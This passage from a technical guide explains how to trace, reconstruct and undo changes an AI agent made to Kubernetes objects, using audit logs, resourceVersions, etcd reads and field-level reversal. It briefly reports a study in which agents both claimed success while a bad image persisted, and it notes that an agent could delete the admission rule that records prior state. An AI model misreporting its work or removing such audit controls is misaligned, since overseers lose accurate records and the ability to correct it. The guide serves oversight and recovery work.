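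An agent's tool server can't easily join the traces by sending its own trace ID either. Programs normally pass a trace on in an HTTP header, but according to the Kubernetes documentation for version 1.36, the API server ignores that header on incoming requests because the server is often open to the public. Debian's packaged copy of the source file *traces.go* is a little more permissive, applying the public-endpoint rule only to callers outside certain privileged groups. An ordinary account like fixer isn't in any of those groups, and a neater trace doesn't justify giving an agent administrator rights.

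Tracing also covers only a sample of requests. The default rate in the proposal is zero, and the example in the Kubernetes documentation uses a rate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of capturing any of the 18 writes in checkout's rollout is about 0.2%. Tracing is good for finding out why requests are slow, but it can't replace the audit log as a record of what happened.

Kubernetes' *KEP-2831* describes a similar feature for the kubelet. Its spans cover the kubelet's own work, such as downloading an image and starting a container, and it also excludes all other controllers. In a preview of version 1.34, Kubernetes (2025) listed production-ready tracing for both the kubelet and the API server. An engineer can use the kubelet's traces to see why a new checkout Pod took a minute to start, but the traces don't link the Pod to the agent's patch.

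Other components can add spans too. Kubernetes' developer guide *trace instrumentation* advises creating a span for a controller's work on an object only when something needs to change. Such a span covers one pass through the controller's code, but Chan points out that much of what users see, such as a ReplicaSet scaling up, takes several passes.

### Proposals to store trace context in objects

Controllers communicate through objects, so the obvious place for a trace ID is the object itself. Kubernetes developers tried this before narrowing their plans. Ecosyste.ms' *Mutating trace admission controller* describes an experimental webhook that wrote a trace context into an annotation called `trace.kubernetes.io/context`. A trace context is the data a program needs to add its span to an existing trace, so a controller could read the annotation and continue the trace.

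There is no clear point at which to remove a context from an object. A web request ends when the user gets a response, but a Deployment stays in etcd, and a change made today can still affect it next month. If every change adds a context, the object keeps growing. Ehira and colleagues say this concern held up two earlier proposals, and they designed the single ID and the merge graph to avoid the problem.

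A related proposal would have added trace metadata to the logs that Kubernetes components write. Its developers first planned it for version 1.20, then postponed it several times, eventually to 1.23. One of them wrote that the community had not approved the design. A Kubernetes triage bot eventually closed the issue because nobody was working on it.

The idea has had more success on platforms where one team owns all the relevant controllers. *Tracing Without Requests* (England, 2026) describes one such platform, which uses the pipeline tool Tekton to build, test and release software. Each controller writes a trace context onto the objects it creates, and the programs that run later add their spans to the same trace. An object called a Snapshot carries the trace from the build to the tests and the release. Each delivery therefore has a single trace, which also shows how long each stage spent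 waiting and how long it spent working.

England argues that the pattern suits any controller that creates objects. It is harder to apply to a long-lived Deployment, because many people and programs update the same object. If the Deployment's annotation holds only one context, each new change replaces the last, and a slow controller may then attribute its actions to the wrong change. Storing every context would again make the annotation grow with each change.

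### A task ID in the Pod template

A team can get part of the benefit today without modifying any controllers. Kubernetes copies annotations from a Deployment's Pod template to the Pods, so an agent or its tool server can add a task ID in the same patch that changes the image:

```
kubectl patch deployment checkout -n shop -p '
spec:
  template:
    metadata:
      annotations:
        shop.example/task: T-481
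    spec:
      containers:
      - name: checkout
        image: registry.example/checkout:1.5'
```

The `create` events for the new ReplicaSet and Pods then contain T-481, provided the audit policy records request bodies. Searching for T-481 finds the agent's patch and the main follow-on actions, even though they have different usernames and auditIDs.

The ID identifies the task that last set the annotation, but that task may not be why a particular Pod exists. A Pod created weeks later to replace one on a failed machine will also contain T-481. The ID can also remain after the pipeline replaces the agent's version. If the pipeline applies a manifest for version 1.6 that has never included the annotation, `kubectl apply` leaves the annotation unchanged, and the new Pods still appear to belong to the agent's task. The pipeline should therefore set the annotation to its own value with every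 release.

This technique suits only changes that alter the Pod template anyway. If the agent were only scaling checkout from three replicas to five, adding the annotation would change the template and make Kubernetes replace all the existing Pods. As with CPIDs, anyone who can edit the Deployment can change the annotation's value.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it proves | What it misses |
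|---|---|---|---|
| Search by owner reference | Request and response bodies | Which objects belonged to the Deployment, and which account created them | Reactions through names or labels |
| Kelemetry | Response bodies and a live watch on the cluster | What an individual write changed | Which of several requests caused a reaction |
| K8NTEXT | An unfiltered log and suitable training data | Nothing by itself, but it suggests likely groups | Custom resources and combined changes |
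| CPIDs | Modified kubectl and controllers, and a trace server | Which traced changes had reached the objects a controller used, if nobody has altered the IDs | Deletions and unmodified controllers |
| API server tracing | A tracing configuration and a place to store traces | What the server did while handling one request | Everything controllers did afterwards |
| Task ID in the Pod template | An agent or tool server that adds the ID | Which Pods came from a template with that ID | Changes outside the template, and why a Pod was created |

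For most teams, recording full bodies in the audit log and putting a task ID in the template takes the least work. An investigator can then trace an ordinary rollout to its cause by searching by owner reference. Kelemetry is worth the extra work on clusters where many controllers and agents change the same objects, since its diffs save investigators from comparing long JSON bodies by eye.

None of these methods would reliably find the cause in the case of the `shop-settings` ConfigMap, where the agent's mistake did no harm until Kubernetes replaced a Pod three days later. The investigator has to start from the failing Pod instead. Its spec lists the ConfigMaps, Secrets and storage claims it uses, and a search for recent writes to each of those objects would find the agent's edit.

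## Reconstructing the state of an object before the change

The agent's edit to `shop-settings` contains the new database address but not the old one, and its patch to checkout contains version 1.5 but not 1.4. To judge or reverse either change, an investigator needs the object's prior state, meaning its content immediately before the agent's request.

The prior state is the version in etcd that the agent's write replaced. The patch to checkout produced `resourceVersion` 90417, so the prior state is the stored version with the same UID and the highest `resourceVersion` below 90417. That version includes the metadata and status as well as the spec. It may differ from what the pipeline last applied, and even from what the agent last read, because controllers also write to the object.

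Requests that created an object, dry runs, rejected requests and patches that changed nothing did not replace an earlier state, so there is none to reconstruct.

### What the agent's own event already contains

The agent's event normally doesn't include the old object, but much of the prior state can be inferred from the response to a patch. A strategic merge patch leaves every field it doesn't mention unchanged, so those fields had the same values before. For example, the agent's patch to checkout contains only an image and the response lists three replicas, so there were also three replicas before the patch. The status is also the same as before, because an ordinary write to a Deployment doesn't change it. Only the old image and a few fields that the server maintains itself can't be recovered this way.

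Before assuming that fields missing from a patch stayed the same, the investigator should check the event's annotations, because a webhook may have changed other fields during the request. The assumption doesn't work for an `update`, which sends the whole object without marking what changed. It is also unsafe for server-side apply, where leaving out a field can remove it.

### A procedure for finding the prior state

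1. Identify the object by its UID, which is in the response to the agent's patch. The name alone could also match an earlier object that someone deleted.
2. Collect every successful `create`, `update` and `patch` with that UID, whoever sent it. Include the `status` and `scale` subresources, and leave out dry runs.
3. Sort these writes by the `resourceVersion` in the response and take the last one before the agent's. Timestamps are less reliable, because requests can overlap and a cluster may have several API servers with different clocks.
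4. Take the full response body. If that write has none, or returned only a small Scale object, go back to the latest full body and add any later changes that the log does contain.
5. Check whether another write could have come between that one and the agent's.
6. Mark the result as exact, partial or unknown.

This command does the second and third steps for a log file:

```
jq -r 'select(.stage == "ResponseComplete" and .responseStatus.code < 300)
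  | select(.verb == "create" or .verb == "update" or .verb == "patch")
  | select(.requestURI | contains("dryRun=All") | not)
  | select(.responseObject.metadata.uid
      == "c2a9e6b4-08d1-4f3a-9b57-6e1d40f7a385")
  | [.responseObject.metadata.resourceVersion, .verb,
     .objectRef.subresource, .user.username, .auditID]
  | @tsv' audit.log | sort -n
```

This search finds only events with response bodies, so the investigator should also search by object name for writes logged at a lower audit level.

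A reconstruction is exact if the investigator has a copy of the whole object and good evidence that no other write changed the object between that copy and the agent's write. It is partial if only some fields are certain, and the investigator should list those fields. It is unknown if there is no reliable value for the fields that the agent changed.

### What resource versions prove about missing writes

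Kubernetes has supported sorting by `resourceVersion` only since version 1.35. Before then, clients had to treat the value as an opaque string, so they could check whether two versions were the same but not which came first. Under *KEP-5504* (2025), clients can compare two versions as whole numbers if both come from the same resource type, such as two Deployments in different namespaces. A cluster must follow this rule to pass the Kubernetes conformance tests, though some extension API servers still use versions that aren't numbers.

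The values are still strings in the JSON, so a log tool that sorts them alphabetically will put "9998" after "10002". The `-n` option in the command above avoids that.

A gap between an object's resource versions doesn't show that a write to it is missing from the log, because etcd raises its counter with every write to any object, including heartbeats from the cluster's machines. Checkout went from 90388 to 90417, and the 28 numbers in between probably belong to other objects. Only consecutive numbers, such as 90416 and 90417, would prove by themselves that no write came between.

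Updates that include a `resourceVersion` are much better evidence, because a successful one identifies the version it replaced. If the request contains 90362 and the log records the write that produced 90362, no other write to the object came between the two. If the log has no record of that write, it is incomplete. This can work even at the Metadata level, because the server copies the `resourceVersion` from the body of an update into the event's `objectRef`.

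The agent's patch doesn't include a `resourceVersion`, so the investigator needs another way to check that nothing changed between the earlier body and the patch. For a Deployment, they can compare `generation` numbers, which go up by one with each change to the spec. If the earlier body has generation 7 and the agent's response has generation 8, the agent's change accounts for the increase, and no other request changed the spec in between, not even one that someone later reversed. The earlier body could still be missing a label change or a status update, because neither raises the number. ConfigMaps and Secrets don't use `generation`, so this check isn't available for `shop-settings`.

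Restoring etcd from a backup can break the order. The revision counter returns to its value at the time of the backup, and later writes can reuse numbers that are already in the log. etcd's `--bump-revision` option adds a large number to the counter during a restore, and the etcd documentation suggests adding a billion for a week-old backup. A jump of that size in the log therefore suggests a restore rather than missing writes.

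### The checkout example, event by event

Suppose one of checkout's Pods failed briefly just before the agent started its repair. The table shows the relevant events, with illustrative values. It leaves out the status updates the controller sent during the pipeline's rollout.

| Event | Time | User | Request | Version in request | Version in response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 Nov, 16:20:10 | Pipeline | `patch`, image from 1.3 to 1.4 | None | 51730 |
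| 2 | 30 Nov, 16:21:05 | Deployment controller | `update` on `status`, rollout finished | 51759 | 51764 |
| 3 | 1 Dec, 10:13:40 | Deployment controller | `update` on `status`, two Pods ready | 51764 | 90362 |
| 4 | 1 Dec, 10:14:20 | Deployment controller | `update` on `status`, three Pods ready | 90362 | 90388 |
| 5 | 1 Dec, 10:15:04.07 | `fixer` | `get` | None | 90388 |
| 6 | 1 Dec, 10:15:04.12 | `fixer` | `patch`, image to 1.5 | None | 90417 |

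Event 4 is the last write before the agent's. The controller was only updating the status, but the response contains the whole Deployment, including the image version, 1.4.

Events 2, 3 and 4 form an unbroken chain, because each request contains the version that the previous event produced. Event 5 shows that 90388 was still the current version about 50 milliseconds before the patch arrived. The generation went from 7 to 8, so the agent's patch was the only change to the spec. A label or the status could have changed in those 50 milliseconds only if that change is missing from an otherwise complete log, so it is reasonable to mark the result as exact.

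Now suppose the administrator had shrunk the log by dropping all events from the service accounts in `kube-system`, including those of the built-in controllers, and by logging reads only at the Metadata level. Events 2, 3 and 4 would be missing, and event 5 would have no body. The latest full copy of the object would be the response to the pipeline's patch the previous afternoon.

| Field | Event 1 | Actual prior state | Agent's response |
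|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| `spec.replicas` | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Revision annotation | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| `status.observedGeneration` | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| `status.readyReplicas` | 3, all running version 1.3 | 3, all running version 1.4 | 3, all running version 1.4 |
| `metadata.resourceVersion` | 51730 | 90388 | 90417 |

Event 1 has the wrong revision and an out-of-date status, because the server sent that response before the controller had acted on the pipeline's change. The agent's response has the correct values for both, so the investigator needs event 1 only for the image. The generation number shows that nothing else changed the spec after the pipeline did, so the reconstructed spec is exact. The reconstructed object is only partial, because the number 90388 appears nowhere in the remaining log.

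An autoscaler would make this harder. If it had raised checkout from three replicas to five overnight, that write would be missing too, and copying the spec from event 1 would give the wrong number of replicas. The agent's response would contain the right number, five, but its generation would be 9. The investigator would know that the missing write changed the number of replicas, but couldn't rule out that it also changed the image. Version 1.4 would then be likely rather than certain, and the investigator could check it against the old ReplicaSet.

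### When an earlier read helps

Agents usually read an object before they change it, and kubectl often does so automatically. The response to that read shows the prior state if the audit policy logged it in full and no other write came between the read and the change. An agent may spend several minutes deciding what to do, which leaves time for other writes, so comparing `resourceVersion` values is safer than assuming that the latest read is current.

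According to the Kubernetes documentation, a `get` with no `resourceVersion` returns the most recent version of an object, but one with `resourceVersion=0` in the URL can return a much older copy from a cache. The audit event's `requestURI` field shows which kind of read it was.

A `list` response can narrow the gap further, because it has one `resourceVersion` for the whole list and another for each object. Suppose Jane lists the shop's Deployments as YAML shortly before the agent's patch. If the list has version 90409 and checkout has version 90388, checkout didn't change between 90388 and 90409, so any missing write must have a version between 90410 and 90416.

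The agent's transcript can be as useful as the log. If the agent ran `kubectl get deployment checkout -o yaml`, the transcript contains nearly the whole object and its `resourceVersion`. Metadata-level audit logging is then enough to show that nothing wrote to the object between that read and the agent's change.

### Deleted objects and namespaces

If the agent deletes checkout instead of patching it, the response normally contains the UID but not the spec, so the investigator has no unchanged fields to copy and no generation number to compare. Event 4 would still supply the whole object. If only event 1 remained, the investigator could not tell from the `delete` event that an autoscaler had changed the replicas since then.

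An object with finalizers can remain in the cluster after the `delete` request, and controllers may change it during that time. The prior state is therefore the version before the agent's request, not the last version before the object disappeared.

A namespace deletion is harder to reconstruct because the agent's event covers only the Namespace object. A controller then deletes the contents with `deletecollection` requests. openSUSE's copy of the *kube-apiserver* manual for version 1.36 lists a setting that speeds up this cleanup by running more deletions at once. If the policy logs the responses to these requests, they are the best place to start, because they can contain full copies of the deleted objects. But a response containing a hundred 5 KB Deployments is about 500 KB, well over the 100 KB at which the server removes bodies if truncation is on.

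Without those responses, the investigator has to find the last write to each object separately. The list of objects may also be incomplete, because it omits any object that nobody has changed since the log began. Comparing the list with Git or a backup can reveal missing objects.

### When the log has no usable body

An object may be older than the log. Status updates help with Deployments, since each one puts a fresh copy of the whole object in the log, including settings that nobody has changed for months. ConfigMaps have no status, so they don't get these updates. If someone last edited the ConfigMap `shop-settings` in March and the log starts in November, no write in the log contains the database address it held before the change.

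How far back the log goes may depend on the Kubernetes version. *kube apiserver*, the flag reference for version 1.35, lists no default limits on the age, number or size of log files. The manual for version 1.36 lists defaults of 366 days, 100 old files and 100 MB per file. At the rate assumed earlier (200 events a second, 2 KB each), 100 files of that size would hold only about seven hours of events. A team that never set these limits should check them when it upgrades, in case the server starts deleting files it used to keep.

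When an administrator starts a storage migration, which Kubernetes has supported by default since version 1.37, a controller rewrites existing objects in a newer storage format without changing their settings. This can put fresh copies of the objects in the log, but the latest write to an object may then not have changed its configuration.

For Secrets, most policies record that a write happened but not its content, so the log alone doesn't reveal the prior state. The Secret itself sometimes does, because if someone created it with `kubectl apply`, an annotation holds the original manifest, including the encoded password. An agent that later changes the password with `kubectl patch` leaves that annotation as it was. This makes the old password recoverable, but also exposes it to anyone who can read the Secret.

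If the server truncated an event, Kubernetes marks it with the annotation `audit.k8s.io/truncated`. The investigator then knows that a write took place but has to use an older copy of the object. A policy that omits managed fields does much less harm, because these fields record which client set each field and contain no settings. The rest of the object can still be reconstructed exactly.

### Sources outside the audit log

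| Source | What it covers | How far back it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-version read | Whole objects of any type | About five minutes by default |
| etcd snapshot | Everything in etcd | The time of each snapshot |
| Last-applied annotation | The last manifest from client-side `kubectl apply` | Until the next `kubectl apply` |
| ReplicaSets and ControllerRevisions | Mainly the Pod template | Ten old revisions by default |
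| Git | The manifests that the team committed | The repository's whole history |
| Backup tool | The objects it selects, and sometimes stored data | The time of each backup |
| Capture before the write | Chosen fields or the whole object | As long as the team keeps the copy |

Helm's release records and Kelemetry's stored differences can also supply old values, as described earlier.

Git is the easiest source to use, but it contains only what the team meant to deploy, not the replicas an autoscaler added or a fix an engineer made directly in the cluster. An investigator can use Git to confirm that the pipeline deployed version 1.4, then check the audit log for later changes.

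### Reading old versions from etcd

etcd keeps old versions of objects for a short time, and the API server can return them. A `get` request can't do this, because the server treats a `resourceVersion` in a `get` as a minimum and may return something newer. A `list` request can ask for an exact version:

```
kubectl get --raw "/apis/apps/v1/namespaces/shop/deployments?fieldSelector=metadata.name%3Dcheckout&resourceVersion=90416&resourceVersionMatch=Exact"
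```

Version 90416 is one less than the version the agent's patch produced, so the response should contain checkout exactly as it was before the patch, even if the audit log has gaps. This isn't guaranteed to work everywhere, because Kubernetes clients are supposed to send back only versions they have received. It should work on a server that uses etcd, which numbers its changes consecutively. If it fails, the investigator can use 90388 instead, but would then have to rule out later writes by other means. In either case, the version of the returned list should match the one in the request.

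The same method works after a deletion. Without the field selector, the request returns every Deployment in the namespace, so one request per resource type could recover the configuration of a deleted namespace.

The investigator has to act quickly because the API server triggers compaction every five minutes, which removes old versions from etcd. Requests for those versions then return status 410. According to Debian's *compact.go*, the interval can stretch to almost ten minutes if one API server fails and another takes over. An administrator can lengthen it with `--etcd-compaction-interval`, which makes the database larger. Raising only etcd's own retention setting doesn't help, because the API server would still trigger compaction every five minutes.

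Etcd snapshots last longer, and each one is a copy of the whole database, including Secrets and custom resources. To read one object, the investigator can restore the snapshot into an empty directory, start a temporary etcd there and look up the object's key, which begins with `/registry` by default. Built-in types are stored in a binary format, so reading them requires a decoder or a temporary API server. Reading an encrypted Secret also requires the cluster's encryption key.

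A snapshot from midnight shows checkout only as it was then, so the investigator still needs the audit log to find out what changed between midnight and 10:15. A snapshot taken just after the agent's change may be more helpful than the midnight one, because it should still contain the earlier versions that etcd hadn't yet discarded.

Customers of EKS, GKE and AKS can't reach etcd directly. *Kubernetes etcd*, a guide to backup and recovery, recommends that they back up their objects with Velero, an open-source tool. Exact-version reads don't need direct access to etcd because they go through the API server.

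### The last-applied annotation and workload revisions

Client-side `kubectl apply` saves the manifest in the `kubectl.kubernetes.io/last-applied-configuration` annotation, which may still contain version 1.4 after the agent's patch. The annotation holds the contents of the configuration file, so it lacks default values and anything that controllers or other commands set.

The `last-applied-configuration` annotation may also be missing or out of date. According to KodeKloud, a training site, `kubectl create` and `kubectl replace` don't save it. If the agent itself uses `kubectl apply`, its manifest replaces the old one in the annotation. Kubernetes' *kubectl apply set-last-applied* describes a command that rewrites the annotation without changing the rest of the object. The managed fields can show roughly when someone last ran `kubectl apply`, which helps an investigator judge how old the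 annotation is.

ReplicaSets are better evidence of what actually ran. The response to the agent's patch has revision 4 in its annotation, because the controller hadn't yet started the new rollout. The ReplicaSet with revision 4 is `checkout-7d9f`, and its template contains version 1.4 along with the old environment variables, ports and memory limits. This command prints the template:

```
kubectl rollout history deployment/checkout -n shop --revision=4
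```

This gives the prior Pod template exactly if the controller had caught up before the agent's patch. The response to that patch shows that it had, since `observedGeneration` is 7 and the patch created generation 8. But if someone had paused the Deployment, its template could contain changes that no ReplicaSet had yet.

The ReplicaSet doesn't preserve the Deployment's own labels, update settings or previous number of replicas. Kubernetes also deletes the ReplicaSet if the agent deletes the Deployment with the default settings. StatefulSets and DaemonSets keep similar histories in ControllerRevision objects.

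### Saving the prior state before the agent writes

A team that expects agents to make changes can save the old object in advance. The simplest way is for the tool server to read the object and save it before each write. Another client could still change the object in between, but the tool server can prevent that by including the version it read:

```
kubectl patch deployment checkout -n shop -p '
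metadata:
  resourceVersion: "90388"
spec:
  template:
    spec:
      containers:
      - name: checkout
        image: registry.example/checkout:1.5'
```

If checkout has changed since the read, the server returns 409 and the tool server has to start again. If the patch succeeds, the saved copy is the exact prior state, and the `resourceVersion` in the event's request body proves it. But any change, even a routine status update, causes a conflict, so patching an object that changes often may take several attempts.

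That works only for requests that go through the tool server. To cover every route, a team can save the old values inside the API server. During admission control, the server has both the new object and the existing one, which it calls `oldObject`. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes rules that can read both objects and add annotations to the request's audit event. This policy saves the old images whenever fixer updates or deletes a Deployment:

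```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: prior-state.shop.example
spec:
  failurePolicy: Ignore
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
      - apiGroups: ["apps"]
        apiVersions: ["v1"]
        operations: ["UPDATE", "DELETE"]
        resources: ["deployments"]
  matchConditions:
    - name: agent-only
      expression: >-
        request.userInfo.username ==
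        'system:serviceaccount:agents:fixer'
  auditAnnotations:
    - key: old-images
      valueExpression: >-
        oldObject.spec.template.spec.containers
        .map(c, c.name + '=' + c.image).join(',')
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: prior-state.shop.example
spec:
  policyName: prior-state.shop.example
  validationActions: [Audit]
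```

The event for the agent's patch would then include the old version:

```json
"annotations": {
  "prior-state.shop.example/old-images":
    "checkout=registry.example/checkout:1.4"
}
```

An admission policy can record an object's earlier values in audit annotations. The server records annotations at the Metadata level, so this works even if the audit policy doesn't log bodies. It also helps on managed services where customers can't edit the audit policy but can create admission policies. With `failurePolicy: Ignore`, an error in the admission policy doesn't block the agent's change, but the annotation may then be missing.

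The method works best for a few important fields. According to Red Hat's *ValidatingAdmissionPolicy [admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1]*, the server cuts each value to 10 KB, and the expression can't be longer than 5 KB. The policy above doesn't cover `kubectl scale`, which needs a separate rule for `deployments/scale`. There is also a small risk that the recorded value is wrong, because the server may repeat the check with a newer `oldObject` if another write gets in first, but the event keeps only the first annotation with a given key.

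An admission webhook can save the whole old object to a separate store, because Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Admission (v1)* specifies that a webhook receives `oldObject` for updates and deletions. The unique ID in the request it receives isn't the auditID, so the webhook should return the saved copy's location as an audit annotation. An investigator can then find the old object directly from the agent's audit event. The webhook should also skip dry runs, and the team has to protect the store because it may contain Secrets.

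An agent that can edit admission policies could remove the rule that saves the old values. Administrators can prevent this by loading the policies from files on the API server's machine, because an agent can't remove those policies with an API request. This feature reached beta in Kubernetes 1.37.

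## Using a reconstructed state to undo the change

An engineer who knows that checkout ran version 1.4 before the agent's patch can restore the old image with one request. That request changes a field in an object, so the running application recovers only if controllers then replace the Pods and the new Pods start. Restoring the image doesn't reverse anything version 1.5 did outside the cluster, such as charging a customer twice.

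*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the change must already have permission to write that state back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. The paper points out that an audit log may meet only the first condition.

### Turning a logged response into a request

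The best copy of the old Deployment is the response to the controller's last status update before the patch, with `resourceVersion` 90388. The server would reject that copy as it stands, because checkout has changed since. This command extracts it and removes the fields that don't belong in a new request:

```
jq 'select(.stage == "ResponseComplete" and .verb == "update")
  | select(.objectRef.resource == "deployments"
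      and .responseObject.metadata.resourceVersion == "90388")
  | .responseObject
  | del(.status, .metadata.resourceVersion, .metadata.generation,
      .metadata.creationTimestamp, .metadata.managedFields,
      .metadata.annotations["deployment.kubernetes.io/revision"])' \
  audit.log > checkout-old.json
```

The server and its controllers maintain all of these fields. Old managed fields would replace the current record of which client set which field. The server ignores `status` in an ordinary write to a Deployment, but some custom resources have no status subresource, and for those an old status would overwrite the current one. The command keeps the UID so that if someone has deleted checkout and created another Deployment with the same name, the server will reject the replacement because the UIDs differ.

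To replace the whole object, the engineer reads the current Deployment, compares it with the old one, adds the current `resourceVersion` to the file and runs `kubectl replace`. If anyone changes checkout after the comparison, the server returns 409. The blog post *Kubernetes ApiServer 并发安全机制* (2022) reports, based on captured kubectl traffic, that `kubectl replace` sends a `resourceVersion`, while `kubectl apply` and `kubectl edit` send patches that skip this check. If the file has no `resourceVersion`, `kubectl replace` looks up the latest one just before writing, so it could overwrite a change the engineer hasn't seen.

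The request also goes through admission control again. A webhook may alter the old object, or a policy the team has added since then may reject version 1.4. Running the command with `--dry-run=server` first would reveal either problem.

### When someone has changed the object since

Suppose Jane raises checkout from three replicas to five an hour after the agent's patch, and the team then decides to undo the patch. The engineer can restore the whole old object or reverse only what the agent changed.

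| Field | Before the agent | Now | After a full restore | After a field-level reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| `spec.replicas` | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The full restore overwrites Jane's change because the old copy contains three replicas. Adding the current `resourceVersion` doesn't prevent this, because the API server uses it only to check that nobody has written to checkout since the engineer last read it.

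A field-level reversal compares three versions of the object: the prior state, the response to the agent's request and the current state. If the agent didn't change a field, the engineer leaves it alone. If the agent changed it and it still has the agent's value, the engineer puts the old value back. If someone has since given it a third value, a person has to decide. For checkout, this leaves one field to reverse:

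```
kubectl patch deployment checkout -n shop --type=json -p '[
  { "op": "test", "path": "/metadata/uid",
    "value": "c2a9e6b4-08d1-4f3a-9b57-6e1d40f7a385" },
  { "op": "test", "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/name",
    "value": "checkout" },
  { "op": "test", "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/image",
    "value": "registry.example/checkout:1.5" },
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/image",
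    "value": "registry.example/checkout:1.4" }
]'
```

The tests make the request fail if this is a different Deployment, if the container has moved in the list, or if someone has already changed the image again. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) distinguishes this kind of guard, which checks the condition a write depends on, from one that checks whether anything has changed. A `resourceVersion` check is the second kind, so it could block the reversal even if the image was still 1.5.

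A partial reconstruction is often enough for this method, because the engineer needs old values only for the fields the agent changed. If the log were missing everything about checkout except its old image, the patch above would still work.

Two experiments outside Kubernetes show how a full restore can erase later changes. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested ways to undo one change to an agent's supporting software while keeping a later one. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 tasks, as expected, because each task included a later change to preserve. Waghmare and Sufi edited text files and then tried to recover them after someone else had made further edits. Restoring the saved file erased the later work, whereas a three-way merge kept edits to separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

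A change to a number can also be undone by reversing the difference. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), which describes a design for agents that repair services, defines the inverse of adding N replicas as removing N. Suppose the agent scaled checkout from three replicas to five and Jane then scaled it to eight. Subtracting the agent's two replicas would leave six, while restoring the old value would leave three. Six is right if Jane meant to add three replicas, but not if she had worked out that the shop needed eight.

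Fields can also depend on each other. Jane may have added replicas because version 1.5 was slow, in which case five is more than version 1.4 needs. It would be more serious if the pipeline had added a setting for version 1.5 that version 1.4 can't read. Comparing fields wouldn't reveal that, so someone who knows the application should review the result.

Client-side `kubectl apply` with the old manifest would leave in place any fields that the agent added with `kubectl edit`. These fields need to be removed explicitly, which a JSON Patch can do with a `remove` operation.

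Server-side apply can help when several clients manage the object. The 409 response to a conflict lists the disputed fields and their managers in a machine-readable form (Kubernetes, 2022). Kluctl, a deployment tool, uses that list to decide which fields to force, then resends the request without the others. An engineer could force the image in the same way and omit the number of replicas.

### Letting controllers reverse their own work

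The agent's patch led to at least 18 writes by controllers and other components, but the engineer normally shouldn't reverse them one by one. Once the Deployment specifies version 1.4 again, its controller switches back to the old ReplicaSet. If the engineer deleted the version 1.5 Pods instead, the new ReplicaSet would replace them with more version 1.5 Pods.

The restored workload is equivalent to the old one, but its Pods have new names, UIDs and addresses, and anything the old Pods held only in memory is gone. The reversal can also fail like any other rollout, for instance if someone has deleted the version 1.4 image from the registry. `kubectl rollout status` shows whether the rollout has finished.

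Restoring the parent isn't always enough. After the engineer corrects the database address in `shop-settings`, any Pods that started with the wrong address still need a restart. A StatefulSet can get stuck after a bad image because, by default, its controller waits for the broken Pod to become ready before continuing. The engineer may have to restore the image and then delete that Pod by hand. Scaling a StatefulSet up creates storage claims for its new Pods, and by default these remain after someone scales it back down.

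Another client may also have copied the unwanted value. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on a live cluster where several Deployments had a bad image. While one agent repaired the Deployments it had found, the other read the bad image from one of them and used it to create a canary, a trial copy intended for a small share of traffic. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. Restoring a parent object doesn't repair copies like this, because the parent doesn't own them. The engineer should search later audit events, from any account, for the unwanted value.

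### Controllers that put the unwanted state back

If the agent changed checkout by committing version 1.5 to Git, a deployment controller such as Argo CD can overwrite an engineer's patch back to version 1.4 within seconds. This happens when Argo CD's self-heal option is on, because it corrects any difference between the cluster and Git. With self-heal off, the patch may last until the next commit, when Argo CD applies the whole configuration again. The lasting remedy is to revert the agent's commit. In an emergency, the engineer can pause automatic syncing, patch the cluster, correct Git and then turn syncing back on.

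If the agent used kubectl and Git still specifies version 1.4, Argo CD's self-heal may already have undone the change, which is another reason to check the current state first. Argo CD can also delete objects it manages that are no longer in Git. If the agent's commit removed an Application's ConfigMap, a copy restored from the log would probably contain Argo CD's tracking label or annotation, so Argo CD could delete it again.

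Operators, which are controllers that manage a particular application, can cause the same problem. Kubernetes strongly recommends that controllers using server-side apply always force conflicts. Strimzi (2026), an operator for the messaging system Kafka, first tries to apply its changes without force. If there is a conflict, it logs an error and retries with force, overwriting the other client's values. An engineer should therefore correct the custom resource that the operator reads, not the objects it generates.

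Autoscalers change a Deployment's replica count. If the agent raised an autoscaler's minimum from three to ten, setting the Deployment back to three would work only until the autoscaler's next check, about 15 seconds later by default. The engineer has to restore the autoscaler's minimum. If the agent changed only the image, the replica count is best left out of the reversal so that the autoscaler can choose it. If the agent scaled the Deployment to zero, the engineer has to set a higher number by hand, because an autoscaler with a minimum above zero normally stops managing a Deployment set to zero.

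If checkout goes back to version 1.5 after the reversal, the audit event for the next write to its spec shows which account made that change.

### Recreating deleted objects

If the agent deleted checkout, the engineer has to create a new object from the old content. The server rejects a `create` request that contains a `resourceVersion`, and it always assigns a new UID. The name, labels and settings can match the original exactly, but references to the old UID no longer work.

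The new UID matters most for owner references. The Deployment controller will create a ReplicaSet and Pods for the new Deployment. If the engineer also restored the old ReplicaSet from the log, the garbage collector would delete that ReplicaSet because its owner reference would contain the deleted Deployment's UID. For dependents that no controller will recreate, the engineer has to create the owner first and put its new UID in their owner references.

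Recreating a deleted service account causes a similar problem. Role bindings refer to the account by name, so they work again, but its old tokens stay invalid because they contain the old UID. A program outside the cluster that used one of them would need a new token.

Some types also contain values that the server or a controller generated. A Job's selector and labels include its old UID, so the engineer has to remove them before recreating the Job. A Service's internal address can stay in the request if it is still free.

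To restore a whole namespace, a sensible order is:

1. the namespace and any missing custom resource definitions
2. service accounts and permissions
3. ConfigMaps, Secrets and storage claims
4. Deployments and other workloads
5. custom resources, once their operators are running
6. admission webhooks, once the services behind them respond

Some objects can be restored out of order. The server accepts a Deployment that refers to a missing ConfigMap, and its Pods start once the ConfigMap exists. But if a webhook blocks requests whenever its service is down, restoring it before that service is running can stop the rest of the recovery.

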